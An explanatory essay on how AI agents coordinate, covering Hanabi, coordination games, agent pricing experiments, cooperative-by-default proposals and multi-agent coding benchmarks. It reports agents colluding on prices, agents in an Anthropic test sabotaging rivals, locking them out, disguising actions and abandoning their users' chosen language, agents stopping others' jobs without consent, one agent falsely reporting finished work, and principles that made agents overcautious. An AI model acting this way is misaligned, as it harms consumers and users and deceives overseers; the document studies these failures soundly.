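Agents that learn together may develop conventions that nobody else knows. The standard test for this is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which each player can see everyone's cards except their own. The players try to build five stacks in order, one for each colour, for a maximum score of 25. They can use a limited supply of hints to tell a partner which of their cards are a certain colour or number, and they lose a life if they play a wrong card.

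In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. They then paired agents from separate training runs. One agent used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while its new partner took it to mean "play your second card".

Their remedy, called other-play, stops agents from relying on arbitrary labels. Swapping the colours in Hanabi leaves the game unchanged, so during training the program shuffles them separately for each agent. One agent may see a card as blue while the other sees it as red. A convention that depends on blue no longer works, and the agents have to find strategies that don't depend on how the colours are labelled.

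A simpler game shows how this lowers scores. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents learn to agree on one of the nine, but strangers trained this way match only one time in nine, for an average score of about 0.11. Other-play agents always score 0.9 because they choose the tenth lever, the only one that differs from the rest.

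The table gives average scores in Hanabi. Some agents were also trained to predict whether each of their cards was playable.

| Training | With training partner | With a stranger trained the same way |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **Other-play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **Self-play with extra task** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **Other-play with extra task** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play barely lowered scores with familiar partners and greatly raised them with strangers. Some agents still learned a private convention, using a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two of the agents. The players averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

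Specialised agents have since improved further. Hayler and colleagues report that the best methods score above 24 with strangers. But the strangers in this kind of test have all learned by the same method. Researchers call this zero-shot coordination. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) distinguishes it from ad-hoc teamplay, in which the partner may be anyone, including a person.

Language models have not been trained together to play Hanabi, and they play it less well than self-play agents but adapt better to different partners. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models from 2025 or earlier, the best of which averaged about 15 to 18 points. When two different models played together, their score fell between what each scored with copies of itself, and did not collapse as the self-play agents' scores did.

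Newer models still make up conventions that their partners don't share. In another of Hayler and colleagues' games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which, scoring 10 points if right and −10 if wrong. Alice can switch on a light without losing points or give up 5 points to remove the wall between them. Nobody has agreed on what the light means, so strangers average about 0 points if Bob guesses from it. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5. Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat", GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog", and each treated its own reading as the natural one.

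GPT-5.2 became more reckless when told that its partner was an identical copy, removing the wall about 5% of the time instead of about 75%. It seems to have assumed that a copy would find the same meaning natural, but its own choices were too inconsistent for that to work. Stronger models were not reliably better. At its highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol only 11%, while the much smaller Qwen3-14B did so more than 95% of the time.

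Hayler and colleagues then gave the agents a short set of written principles telling them to avoid any strategy that depends on an arbitrary convention. The agents now consistently removed the wall. Failures became rarer in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2. But the principles also made the agents too cautious. In a game where partners had time to build a convention as they played, they took the safe option instead, and their scores fell from 96 and 83 to 50. In a game about crossing a fragile bridge, the agents sometimes waited for each other to go first.

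Agents that follow such principles need no agreement of their own, but their developers would have to agree on the principles before the agents meet. The same is true of other-play, which works best when the partner has learned in the same way.

### Matching prices without talking

Agents can also coordinate at the expense of people outside the group. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, which cost each of them 10 wholesale. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched each other's prices "to the penny" by reading a public listings board.

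Suppose four sellers all charge 15, and 100 customers buy from the cheapest seller or split evenly if prices are equal. Each seller gets 25 customers and makes a profit of 5 on each, or 125 per round. A seller that drops its price to 14.99 wins every customer and makes 499 in that round. But if the others respond by selling at 10 from then on, it makes nothing more. It would have earned 500 over four rounds by keeping its price at 15. The sellers don't need to discuss any of this if they can see each other's prices, so the listings board serves much the same purpose as the marks on the robots' map.

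We can decide whether agents have coordinated by asking what each would have done without the others. The 18 agents that chose the same branch name would probably each have chosen it alone, so their agreement came from their design rather than from coordination. The sellers set their prices in response to the listings, so they did coordinate.

It is harder to say whether the silent sellers also cooperated. Matching prices alone do not show that they did, because fierce competition also drives sellers to the same price, close to the wholesale cost of 10. Anthropic calls the behaviour collusion but does not report how far above 10 the prices settled. The sellers with a private channel more clearly cooperated. They shared the goal of keeping prices up, which none could achieve alone, and had agreed to pursue it, so they would satisfy even Norman's strict definition, as the two airlines did.

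An experimenter could learn more about the silent sellers by adding one that cuts its price for a single round. Sellers that merely copy the lowest price would lower theirs and keep them low, whereas sellers that had been holding up a common price would return to it after the cut ended. That would be cooperation by the working definition, even though the sellers exchanged no messages.

Cutting off messages is therefore a weak safeguard against collusion. A market operator could publish prices late or only as averages, so that sellers could not quickly detect a price cut. But customers need current prices to find the cheapest seller.

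## Should machines with different owners cooperate by default?

A hospital that owns two robots can program each to give way whenever that saves time overall. A city can't do this with the delivery robots of rival firms, because each firm programs its own. *Designed to Cooperate* (Loke, 2021) argues that firms should build such machines to cooperate from the start, as engineers already design for privacy and security. A machine that shares a public space should first try to cooperate, and consider alternatives only if problems arise.

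In Loke's examples, a delivery robot and a cleaning robot make way for each other, and robots from different makers pass through a narrow stretch of pavement in single file to leave room for pedestrians, even if this delays them. Robots also warn each other of hazards and help those that break down. Loke regards a machine that doesn't cooperate in public as unethical as well as inefficient. There is also a commercial reason to behave well, since cities can keep robots out, and San Francisco severely restricted delivery robots on its pavements.

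The proposal has two principles, both inspired by Kant's test of whether you could want everyone to follow the rule you are acting on. One is "cooperate first", which Loke thinks passes the test. The other is to ask, before acting, "what strategy would I want all of us to play?" Loke calls this the K-question and takes it from the economist John Roemer. An ordinary self-interested agent instead chooses what is best for itself, given what the others are likely to do.

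### A blocked pavement

Loke applies the principles to the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Suppose a fallen sign blocks a pavement, and two robots from different firms can move it only by pushing together. If both push, each gains 10. A robot that takes a detour gains 6 whatever the other does. A robot that pushes alone gains nothing, because it arrives too late.

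| | B pushes (stag) | B takes the detour (rabbit) |
|---|---|---|
| **A pushes (stag)** | 10 and 10 | 0 and 6 |
| **A takes the detour (rabbit)** | 6 and 0 | 6 and 6 |

A robot that asks the K-question compares the 10 it would get if every robot pushed with the 6 it would get if every robot took the detour, and pushes. "Cooperate first" gives the same answer. Loke calls cooperation clearly the best strategy in this game, but that is true only if the partner is likely to cooperate too. If B pushes with probability p, A can expect 10p from pushing and 6 from the detour, so A should push only if p is at least 0.6. A robot that expects half of all robots to push should take the detour.

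The threshold is much lower if the robots will meet again and A can change its mind. Suppose they will face ten such obstacles, and B either always pushes or never does. A pushes at the first obstacle and switches to the detour for the other nine if B doesn't help. It gains 100 with a helpful partner and 9 × 6 = 54 with an unhelpful one, compared with 60 if it takes every detour. Pushing first is worthwhile if the probability that B is helpful is at least 6 ÷ 46, or about 0.13. This favours Loke's version of the rule, which lets a machine turn to alternatives after a failed attempt.

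The two principles lead to different choices if the detour turns out to be worth 12 to each robot. Robots that insist on cooperating first still push the sign and gain 10 each, while robots that ask the K-question take the detour and gain 12 each. Asking the K-question leads to the better choice but requires more knowledge. Loke notes that two machines may have different ideas of the payoffs, so both could ask the question sincerely and still act differently.

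The answers a machine considers also matter. In a narrow passage, robots coming from opposite sides need different instructions, so the K-question helps only if they apply it to rules, such as "the eastbound robot goes first", rather than to single actions.

### A partner that takes advantage

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does better by not cooperating, even when the partner cooperates. Suppose each of two robots can send the other its sensor data about the route ahead. Sending lowers a robot's payoff by 2, because it uses battery power and incurs data charges, and receiving raises it by 5.

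| | B sends | B keeps its data |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends** | 3 and 3 | −2 and 5 |
| **A keeps its data** | 5 and −2 | 0 and 0 |

Under both principles a robot should send, since everyone gets 3 if all send and nothing if none do. But whatever its partner does, a robot gains 2 more by keeping its data, so in a single meeting it does better not to send, however much it trusts its partner. If A always sends and B never does, A loses 200 over a hundred meetings while B gains 500. Loke accepts that a machine disposed to cooperate risks being taken advantage of. A firm whose robots lost this way would have good reason to reprogram them.

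A better answer is a strategy for the whole series of meetings. A robot can use tit-for-tat, sending its data at the first meeting and then doing whatever its partner did at the previous one. If every robot follows this strategy, each gains 3 per meeting. Against a partner that never sends, a robot loses 2 at the first meeting and nothing after that.

Even a selfish robot does best by cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner if they are likely enough to meet again. Let d be the probability that the two will meet again after each meeting. Sending data every time earns 3 ÷ (1 − d) in total, while keeping it every time earns 5 at the first meeting and nothing afterwards. Sending is at least as good if d is 0.4 or more. Robots in a large city may seldom meet the same partner twice, so they would need a shared record of which robots had cooperated and a reliable way to identify each other.

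Tit-for-tat also works poorly when messages get lost. If A's data fails to arrive once, B holds back at the next meeting and A holds back at the one after. They then keep taking turns gaining 5 and losing 2, which averages 1.5 instead of 3. A robot that sometimes shares anyway after a missing message would end this cycle, though it would be slightly easier to exploit.

### What a certificate could show

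Loke suggests that cities admit only robots certified as "pro-social and cooperative". To be certified, a robot could take something like a driving test, partly in simulation. A city could also run a platform from which robots download local rules for cooperating.

A certificate would help at the blocked pavement. Suppose certified robots push 95% of the time and others 30%. If robots can't tell which partners are certified, about 46% of them must be certified for the average chance of help to reach 60%. If they can read each other's certificates, there is no minimum, because a robot can push with a certified partner, for an expected payoff of 9.5, and take the detour when it meets any other.

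If a certificate shows that a robot always sends its sensor data, robots that never send theirs could exploit that robot. The certificate should therefore show that a robot cooperates only with those that cooperate in return.

Loke concedes that no test can cover every situation a robot may meet. Testing is also difficult because machines can behave the same way for different reasons. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, distinguish agents that value another's success for its own sake from agents that help because it serves their own goals. The second kind may stop helping when a partner can no longer repay them. Testers can look for this by varying whether the partner will learn what the agent chose. If the choice changes, the agent was helping partly because it expected repayment.

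Perrault and Wilder tried designs of this kind on leading language models. They told each model that it ran on a platform where it had to pay 10 credits a round for its own computing and would be shut down if its balance fell below zero. The model then chose between packages of work that earned different amounts for itself and for another model. The researchers found that substantively different mechanisms drove different models' behaviour. Describing the task or the agent's role differently could also change behaviour dramatically, so a certificate based on one set of tests would be a poor guide to how such agents behave elsewhere.

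### Promising only one's own behaviour

Mark Burgess proposed promise theory in 2004 for software agents that manage computers in data centres. The theory starts from what a machine can control, and its basic rule is that an agent may make promises only on its own behalf (Burgess, 2026, *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*).

Robot A can promise to push the sign blocking the pavement, but it can't promise that the two robots will clear it, because that also depends on B. Cooperation needs at least two promises, an offer from one agent and an acceptance from the other, and covers only what both promises include. If A offers to push between 10:00 and 10:20, and B agrees to use that help between 10:10 and 10:30, they can count on cooperating only from 10:10 to 10:20. A promise can also be conditional, such as "I will push if the street is clear", but the agent then depends on whoever tells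 it about the street.

Burgess contrasts a promise with an imposition, which is an attempt to make another agent accept something it has not agreed to, such as throwing a ball to someone without warning. Impositions tend to fail because the receiver may not notice them or may have no reason to comply. The orders in class D of the SAE taxonomy avoid this problem only because the receiver has already agreed to obey them. In promise theory, that agreement is a promise by the receiver about its own behaviour.

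The theory's most debatable claim is the Downstream Principle, under which the receiver of a promise has the final say over the outcome. If A fails to turn up, B should have planned for that by finding another helper or keeping time for the detour. This is sound engineering advice and matches the rule that a merging car must always have a fallback. It is harsher as a way to allocate responsibility, since a pedestrian whose way is blocked by two robots in conflict never chose to rely on either. Burgess treats moral blame as a separate human judgement that the theory cannot settle.

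Promise theory requires less of machines than Loke does. An agent need not be disposed to help, as long as others know what it has promised and can make other plans. It also provides less protection than a joint intention, because if A drops out, it has no duty to tell B unless it promised to. The theory suggests that a certificate should contain specific promises about the robot's own behaviour, such as "gives way to anyone already in the passage", which are easier to test than a general disposition to cooperate.

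### Understanding, communication, commitment and institutions

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out a research programme on how people and machines can find ways to benefit each other. It distinguishes "vertical" coordination, between a person and the machine that serves them, from "horizontal" coordination, between principals whose interests all count. Perfect obedience solves only the vertical problem, since two robots that each obey their own firm perfectly can still block each other in a passage.

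The programme has four parts, each of which deals with a different obstacle to cooperation.

**Understanding** is enough when agents would cooperate if they knew each other's preferences. Suppose B will only use the north route, and A will take either route as long as they travel together. If A doesn't know B's preference, it may go south, and both lose. Once A knows, it goes north without further discussion.

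**Communication** helps when several outcomes are stable and the agents need to settle on one. If A announces that it will push the sign and B believes it, B does best by pushing too, which gives A a reason to keep its word. A has no motive to lie, since a robot that plans to take the detour gains 6 whatever B does. When the robots exchange sensor data, B can't rely on A's announcement "I will send", because a robot that wants free data would say the same.

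**Commitment** addresses that problem. If A can bind itself to send if and only if B sends, B must choose between getting 3 and getting nothing, so it will send. A promise to send regardless would not work, because B would take the data and give nothing back. Dafoe and colleagues describe a similar case on the road, where one driver will let another cross in front only if the other keeps moving and doesn't stay in the lane. Contracts, reputations and trusted third parties can make such promises binding. Tamper-proof sensor records could show afterwards who broke a promise.

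**Institutions** are the rules around an interaction, from informal norms to laws, and they can change the payoffs. If a city fined each robot 3 for keeping its data, a robot whose partner sends would gain 2 by keeping its data and 3 by sending it. A robot whose partner doesn't send would lose 3 by keeping its data and 2 by sending it. Sending would be better in both cases, as it would be with any fine above 2.

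The game of Chicken shows why individual good behaviour may need this support. Two cars approach each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. In the version that Dafoe and colleagues use, each gets 1 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, it gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. A firm could therefore gain by making it known that its cars never swerve. A cooperative car that meets one of them would still do better to swerve, since it would get 0.5 instead of 0. Retaliation would hurt the victim as well as the offender, so it is better for a regulator to forbid such commitments or to decide in advance who has priority.

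Each of these abilities can also do harm. Agents that cooperate well with each other may do so against outsiders, as the sellers that silently matched prices did. The ability to make credible promises also lets an agent make credible threats. Loke's robots in single file leave room for pedestrians because somebody took pedestrians' interests into account. If the robots were designed to follow whatever rule would work best for robots if all of them followed it, they might fill the pavement for efficiency.

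Loke's proposal is mainly about how each machine should be disposed to act, whereas Dafoe and colleagues give as much weight to the conditions in which it acts. Experiments with language-model agents offer some evidence on which matters more.

### A separate agent for each user

People's software agents already share resources. For example, a tool from the delivery company DoorDash lets several people's agents add to one group order (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, research summary, November 2026). *Worse Together*, the full study (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), tested what happens when each user has a separate agent and the users' wishes compete.

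The researchers built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. A coordinator was one agent that served all the users. In a peer-to-peer team, each user had an agent, and the agents could message each other. A silent team was the same but without messaging. No team had a built-in common goal. The researchers usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

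In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget. In one scenario, four users wanted a total of 288 million tokens but had only 100 million to share. In another setting, four programmers each wanted a correction added to a shared program before a deadline, but there was too little testing capacity for all of them. In a third, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, which could see them only by moving someone's routine appointment to another time. In the last, groups arranged a shared food order, restaurant booking or trip, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication.

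The table lists results for Claude Opus 5 first, then Claude Sonnet 5. Scores for the computing budget and the shared program are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic score is the percentage of urgent patients seen in time whose displaced patient was also rebooked.

| Setting | Coordinator | Peer-to-peer team | Most effective remedy | Result with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | 64 and 32 | 30 and 12 | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users, but not with 16 |
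| **Shared program** | 92 and 93 | 81 and 78 | A stated order of priority, and a lead that drops the last item | 97 and 97 |
| **Clinic** | 84 and 74 | 71 and 65 | Specific instructions on booking | 95 and 92 |
| **Group orders and bookings** | Met the request about twice as often as the team | | No checkout until the agent has read its messages, plus notes on lines of the order and acknowledgements from their owners | Rescued 79% and 72% of failed runs |

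In the computing setting, much of the loss came from agents that did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Silent teams did even worse, reaching 7% of the best value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

Models also differed in how often they stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent. The OpenAI and Alibaba models did so between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. Yet runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Leaving other people's jobs alone is considerate, but when the budget cannot cover every job, agents still have to decide which ones to stop or shrink.

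A lead agent with no jobs of its own supplied that decision and improved the results even when it could only advise. For the shared program, agents with a clear order of priority didn't need a lead. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the order alone as with a lead, and Sonnet 5 agents did too when they were also told to drop the last item.

At the clinic, agents often failed to act on what they knew. Among cases where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls and the patient missed the deadline, at least one Opus 5 agent eventually had all the facts in 80%. Many agents booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment, or offered advice instead of a visit. The most effective instructions told agents to avoid both mistakes, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. Messages between agents helped little. With every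 model but one, teams that didn't exchange messages did as well or better, probably because all the agents could read the same patient notes.

With group orders, the request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late. Across four models, the request had been sent to that agent in 94–99% of completed runs but had entered its context in only 47–67%. The final order met the request 56–68% of the time when it was in the agent's context, and 19–36% of the time when it wasn't. Rerunning the failed cases fixed 46% of them with Opus 5 and 30% with Sonnet 5, and giving one lead agent sole control of the checkout helped no more than that. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% and 62%. Adding the notes and acknowledgements raised this to 79% and 72%, though the margins of error overlapped.

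These results are some evidence against relying on good dispositions alone. Paliskara and colleagues also gave the ordering agents house rules against overriding each other and checking out early. The teams improved, but they still performed well below the coordinator, and agents kept overriding each other. The change to the platform did not depend on agents remembering to be considerate. But the clinic shows that instructions can be enough when they specify exactly what to do.

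The comparison with a coordinator needs care because the coordinator saw every user's request, which rival firms or private individuals may not want to give to one agent. It also aimed for the best group total, which can leave one user with nothing when there isn't enough for everyone. That user might prefer a separate agent even if the group does worse. All the settings were simulated. Language models judged whether agents had obtained consent, without a check against human judgement, but the main scores did not depend on those judgements.

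### Agents with incompatible tasks

The users in those settings could compromise, but in August 2026 Anthropic reported a test in which only one of three agents could get what its user wanted. Three copies of a model each had four hours to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each with instructions to use a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model.

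Agents from every model soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Without being instructed to, they began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own by shutting down rival programs, locking each other out of the machine and disguising what they were doing.

How the conflict ended depended on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed on how to settle the conflict. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force, with one agent shutting out the rest, or never settled. In other runs, all but one of the agents gave up. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

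The 98% figure is based on how the runs ended, so it makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some runs, one agent won by force, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. Anthropic found that more capable models were not consistently more cooperative, and that they could take forceful action faster. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They then removed their sabotage, apologised and asked for a person to decide.

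A rule to cooperate first would have helped in the early minutes, when each agent could have asked who else was working on the program before taking countermeasures, but it would not have settled which language to use. The agents shared a machine and, presumably, an employer, so one instruction about who owned the program would have prevented the conflict.

### May an agent give up its user's goal?

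In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled the matter by holding a contest to see which language made the program run fastest. The losers handed the program over to the agent using Rust. The agents agreed to this, but their users had not asked for Rust or agreed to a contest.

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood distinguish two ways that delegating to agents can go wrong. A failure of control means that an agent does not act in line with its principal's preferences, and a failure of cooperation means that agents work badly together. The sabotage was a failure of cooperation, and the losers' concession looks like a failure of control.

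The sabotage was probably also a failure of control. Anthropic points out that an instruction such as "buy me new shoes" comes with unstated limits on price and size. Someone who asks an agent to rewrite a program presumably doesn't want it to lock colleagues out of a shared machine. If the agent stops the sabotage, its user therefore loses nothing they were entitled to expect. Abandoning the chosen programming language is different, because the user asked for that language.

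A user might still prefer a concession to a fight. Suppose each user values the program at 12 in the chosen language, 4 in another language, and nothing if the agents go on wrecking each other's work. A fair contest among three agents is worth (12 + 4 + 4) ÷ 3, or about 6.7, to each user. But the contest Anthropic describes was not obviously fair, because the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral and still favour Rust. If this gave it an 80% chance of winning and the others 10% each, the contest would be worth 10.4 to its user and only 4.8 to each of the others. If the agents had paused and asked their users, who then drew lots, each user could expect 6.7 minus any loss from the delay. The other two users would be better off this way as long as that loss was less than about 1.9.

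When there is time, an agent in this position should stop, leave everything in a state people can restore, and report the conflict. It can propose a settlement, but its user should decide whether to accept one that gives up the goal. This also protects users from agents that are better at proposing contests.

Two cars approaching a merge have no time to ask their owners, so they need authority in advance. This is why the European entry on agreement-seeking cooperation requires both the ability and the authority to agree on a plan. An owner could allow a car to lose up to three seconds at any merge and two minutes over a journey, and to refuse all requests on the way to a hospital. A car that gives way within those limits is following its owner's instructions. Similarly, a personal assistant could be free to swap one restaurant for another but not to change the time of a meal that has to fit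 a medication schedule.

Such limits encourage bargaining. If other cars learn that one maker's cars will always accept a three-second delay, they have a reason to ask for three seconds when they need only one. To keep requests honest, the asking car would then have to give something in return, such as a payment or a recorded promise of a future favour. The owner should also get a report of what the car has conceded, because without it the owner cannot tell whether the limits are too generous.

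## Do current AI agents act on each other's intentions?

A car that asks another for a gap gains nothing unless the other car makes room. Language-model agents can explain their plans to each other in fluent English, but the receiver may do what it would have done without the explanation. To find out whether agents act on each other's intentions, researchers need to measure how a message changes the receiver's behavior.

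### Signalling and listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to its observations or actions, and positive listening if the messages it receives change its behaviour. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that signalling does not guarantee communication, because the receiver may ignore even the most informative message.

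Suppose robots A and B travel in opposite directions between two wings of the hospital. A north and a south corridor join the wings, and neither is wide enough for the robots to pass. Each day A tosses a coin to choose a corridor and truthfully announces its choice. The message carries one bit of information about A's plan, since it settles a question with two equally likely answers. But B takes the north corridor whatever A announces. The influence of A's messages on B is

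I = Σ p(m) p(a|m) log₂[p(a|m) ÷ p(a)]

where the sum covers every message m and every action a, p(m) is the probability of the message, p(a|m) is the probability that B takes the action after that message, and p(a) is the action's average probability over all messages. Because B acts the same way after either message, p(a|m) equals p(a). The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the influence is zero. The robots block each other on half of all days, as often as if A had sent nothing.

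The table compares this with three other rules that B could follow.

| B's rule | Influence of A's message | Days on which they block each other |
|---|---|---|
| **Always goes north** | 0 bits | half |
| **Avoids the corridor A names, three times in four** | 0.19 bits | a quarter |
| **Always avoids the corridor A names** | 1 bit | none |
| **Always takes the corridor A names** | 1 bit | all |

Influence is therefore a measure of listening, and says nothing about whether the receiver responds helpfully. Researchers have to check the outcome as well.

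They also have to compare different messages in the same situation. Suppose that on half of the days B has a parcel for A and takes the corridor A names, and on the other days B takes the other corridor. Whichever corridor A names, B goes north half the time. A record of only messages and actions would show no connection between them, although A's message decided B's route every day. Lowe and colleagues therefore use a counterfactual test, in which they keep the situation fixed, change only the message, and calculate how much the receiver's choice changes.

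They applied the test to pairs of small neural networks that learned to play simple games. Both players could see how much each combination of actions would earn, and they exchanged messages before acting. The messages were clearly related to the senders' next actions, so the players seemed to be announcing their plans. But changing the message had almost no effect on the receiver 89% of the time in the smallest games and 99.9% of the time in the largest.

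When the researchers replaced every message with a random one before delivery, the messages senders produced still indicated their actions just as consistently. Each network used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message, so the message reflected the action as a side effect. With separate layers, the relationship almost disappeared. Receivers had little to gain from using the messages, because they could predict the other player's action about as well from the payoffs alone.

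Engineers could test language-model agents in the same way. They could save an agent's state just before a message arrives, deliver "I will edit the login page" in some runs and "I will edit the search page" in others, and compare what the agent edits. A simpler test is to remove the message channel and see whether the results get worse. This is less precise because agents may also work differently when they don't have to put their plans into words.

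### CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) used the simpler test on pairs of coding agents. The benchmark has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same program. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and the researchers wrote joint solutions to confirm that the features can work together. But in 77% of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict when merged.

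Each agent sees only the description of its own feature and works on its own copy of the program. It can message its partner at any time, and the message appears in the partner's next step. When both agents have finished, software merges their versions. If the usual merge methods fail, a small language model tries to resolve trivial conflicts. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent also builds both features.

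The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 48 | 28 | 28 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 47 | 26 | 27 |
| **MiniMax-M2** | 36 | 14 | 15 |
| **Qwen3-Coder** | 22 | 13 | 15 |
| **Qwen3-Instruct** | 6 | 5 | 3 |

The two leading models succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks when two agents worked together, and on nearly half when one agent did everything. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. In a small trial of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

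The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. These messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models but made no significant difference to success.

The way the benchmark merges the work partly explains why messages made no difference to the final success rate. With an ordinary merge and no further repair, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 20% of tasks with messages and 14% without, and Sonnet 4.5 pairs on 17% and 12%. The repair steps then rescued more work from the pairs without messages, which closed the gap. The messages had mostly helped the agents avoid merge problems that software could fix afterwards.

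So the messages probably did influence the agents, but mainly in where they made their changes. Khatua and colleagues contrast this with agreeing on what the changes should do. In one task, the program had a function that sorts items into groups, such as users by city. The first agent had to add an option, off by default, to treat "CA" and "ca" as different cities. The second had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belonged in the same few lines, and the agents exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, and settled who would edit which lines. To avoid a conflict, the second agent put both options into its version, but it reported that the option for "CA" and "ca" was on by default. The first agent did not correct this, and the task failed.

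The researchers may have encouraged this emphasis with their instructions. They told the agents to prevent all merge conflicts and to give each other exact file names and line numbers, but did not tell them to confirm how the two features should behave together. Khatua and colleagues report that improving the instructions brought only marginal gains, so different wording might not have helped much.

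### Why the pairs failed

Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause. In 42% of them, the cause was a wrong expectation, meaning that one agent had clearly explained what it was doing but its partner carried on as if that work did not exist. With only 50 runs, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 55%.

In one exchange, an agent warned its partner that adding a certain piece of code would cause a conflict, because the agent was writing that code itself. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that code. The partner's faulty version ended up in the merged program.

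In another 32% of the failures, an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged program did not contain the check. A duty to inform would not have been enough here, because the partner did receive a report, but a false one, and could not verify it without access to the other agent's copy of the program.

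The remaining 26% were communication failures. For example, an agent asked its partner which of two approaches it preferred and got no answer, and both kept working from assumptions that might not match.

Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may contribute to the wrong expectations. A model learns to be wary of statements it can't verify, because users may try to mislead it. But two agents working on separate copies of a program have to rely on such statements from each other. The researchers have not tested this idea.

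A few successful pairs behaved in ways that were rare among the pairs that failed. Some divided the work and both confirmed the division. Others claimed particular files or ranges of lines, which made the division clear. In others, one agent let its partner choose between complete plans that specified what each agent would do. Pairs that sent a plan in their first turn had merge conflicts in 29% of runs, compared with 52% for other pairs. Early planning may not fully explain the difference, since agents that plan early may also be more careful in other ways.

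In a later version of the study, presented at a conference in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same restrictions, while agents solved three out of ten. On tasks where each agent could build its own feature when working alone, pairs of the best models still failed about half the time, so a lack of programming skill cannot explain those failures. They add in this version that agents had trouble using version-control tools, which record and combine changes to a program, to coordinate while they worked.

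*AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the researchers think developers will have to train models to collaborate, because better prompts won't be enough. It also lists changes to the tools, such as ways to verify that an agent has kept a commitment and more frequent checks that the two agents' work fits together.

### Later models on the same tasks

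GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 are now far behind the best models. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report newer results on CooperBench and serious faults in the benchmark. They judged 183 of its 652 tasks invalid, in most cases because the hidden tests required something the task description contradicted or left open. For instance, one description calls an option "compress", while the tests call it "compression".

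On the other 469 tasks, pairs of GPT-5.5 agents succeeded 59% of the time. Even if they had failed every excluded task, their success rate on the full set would be 42%, well above GPT-5's 28%. The newer pairs also had a version-control tool, which may explain some of the improvement.

A single GPT-5.5 agent did better than a pair. But a team with a lead agent and a shared record of the tasks did better than the single agent, succeeding 74% of the time. In a separate comparison on 47 tasks, a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent solved 26 and an ordinary pair solved 13.

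Du and colleagues' own system, Relic, solved 28 of those 47 tasks with two Opus 4.6 agents and no leader. In Relic, agents propose rules for working together, and software enforces the rules they adopt. The two agents also review each other's changes and test the combined program before submitting it. The pair solved two more tasks than the single agent, too few to show that it was better, but it avoided the usual loss. On the full set of 469 tasks, Relic solved 79%. It failed 123 of the excluded tasks and passed 21, so the exclusions raised its score, although Du and colleagues excluded the same tasks for every system they compared.

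### Two users and one program

The agents in CooperBench knew that they had a partner, but when different people send agents to work on the same program, the agents may not know about each other. To study such cases, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) created 155 pairs of requests and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of them in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*.

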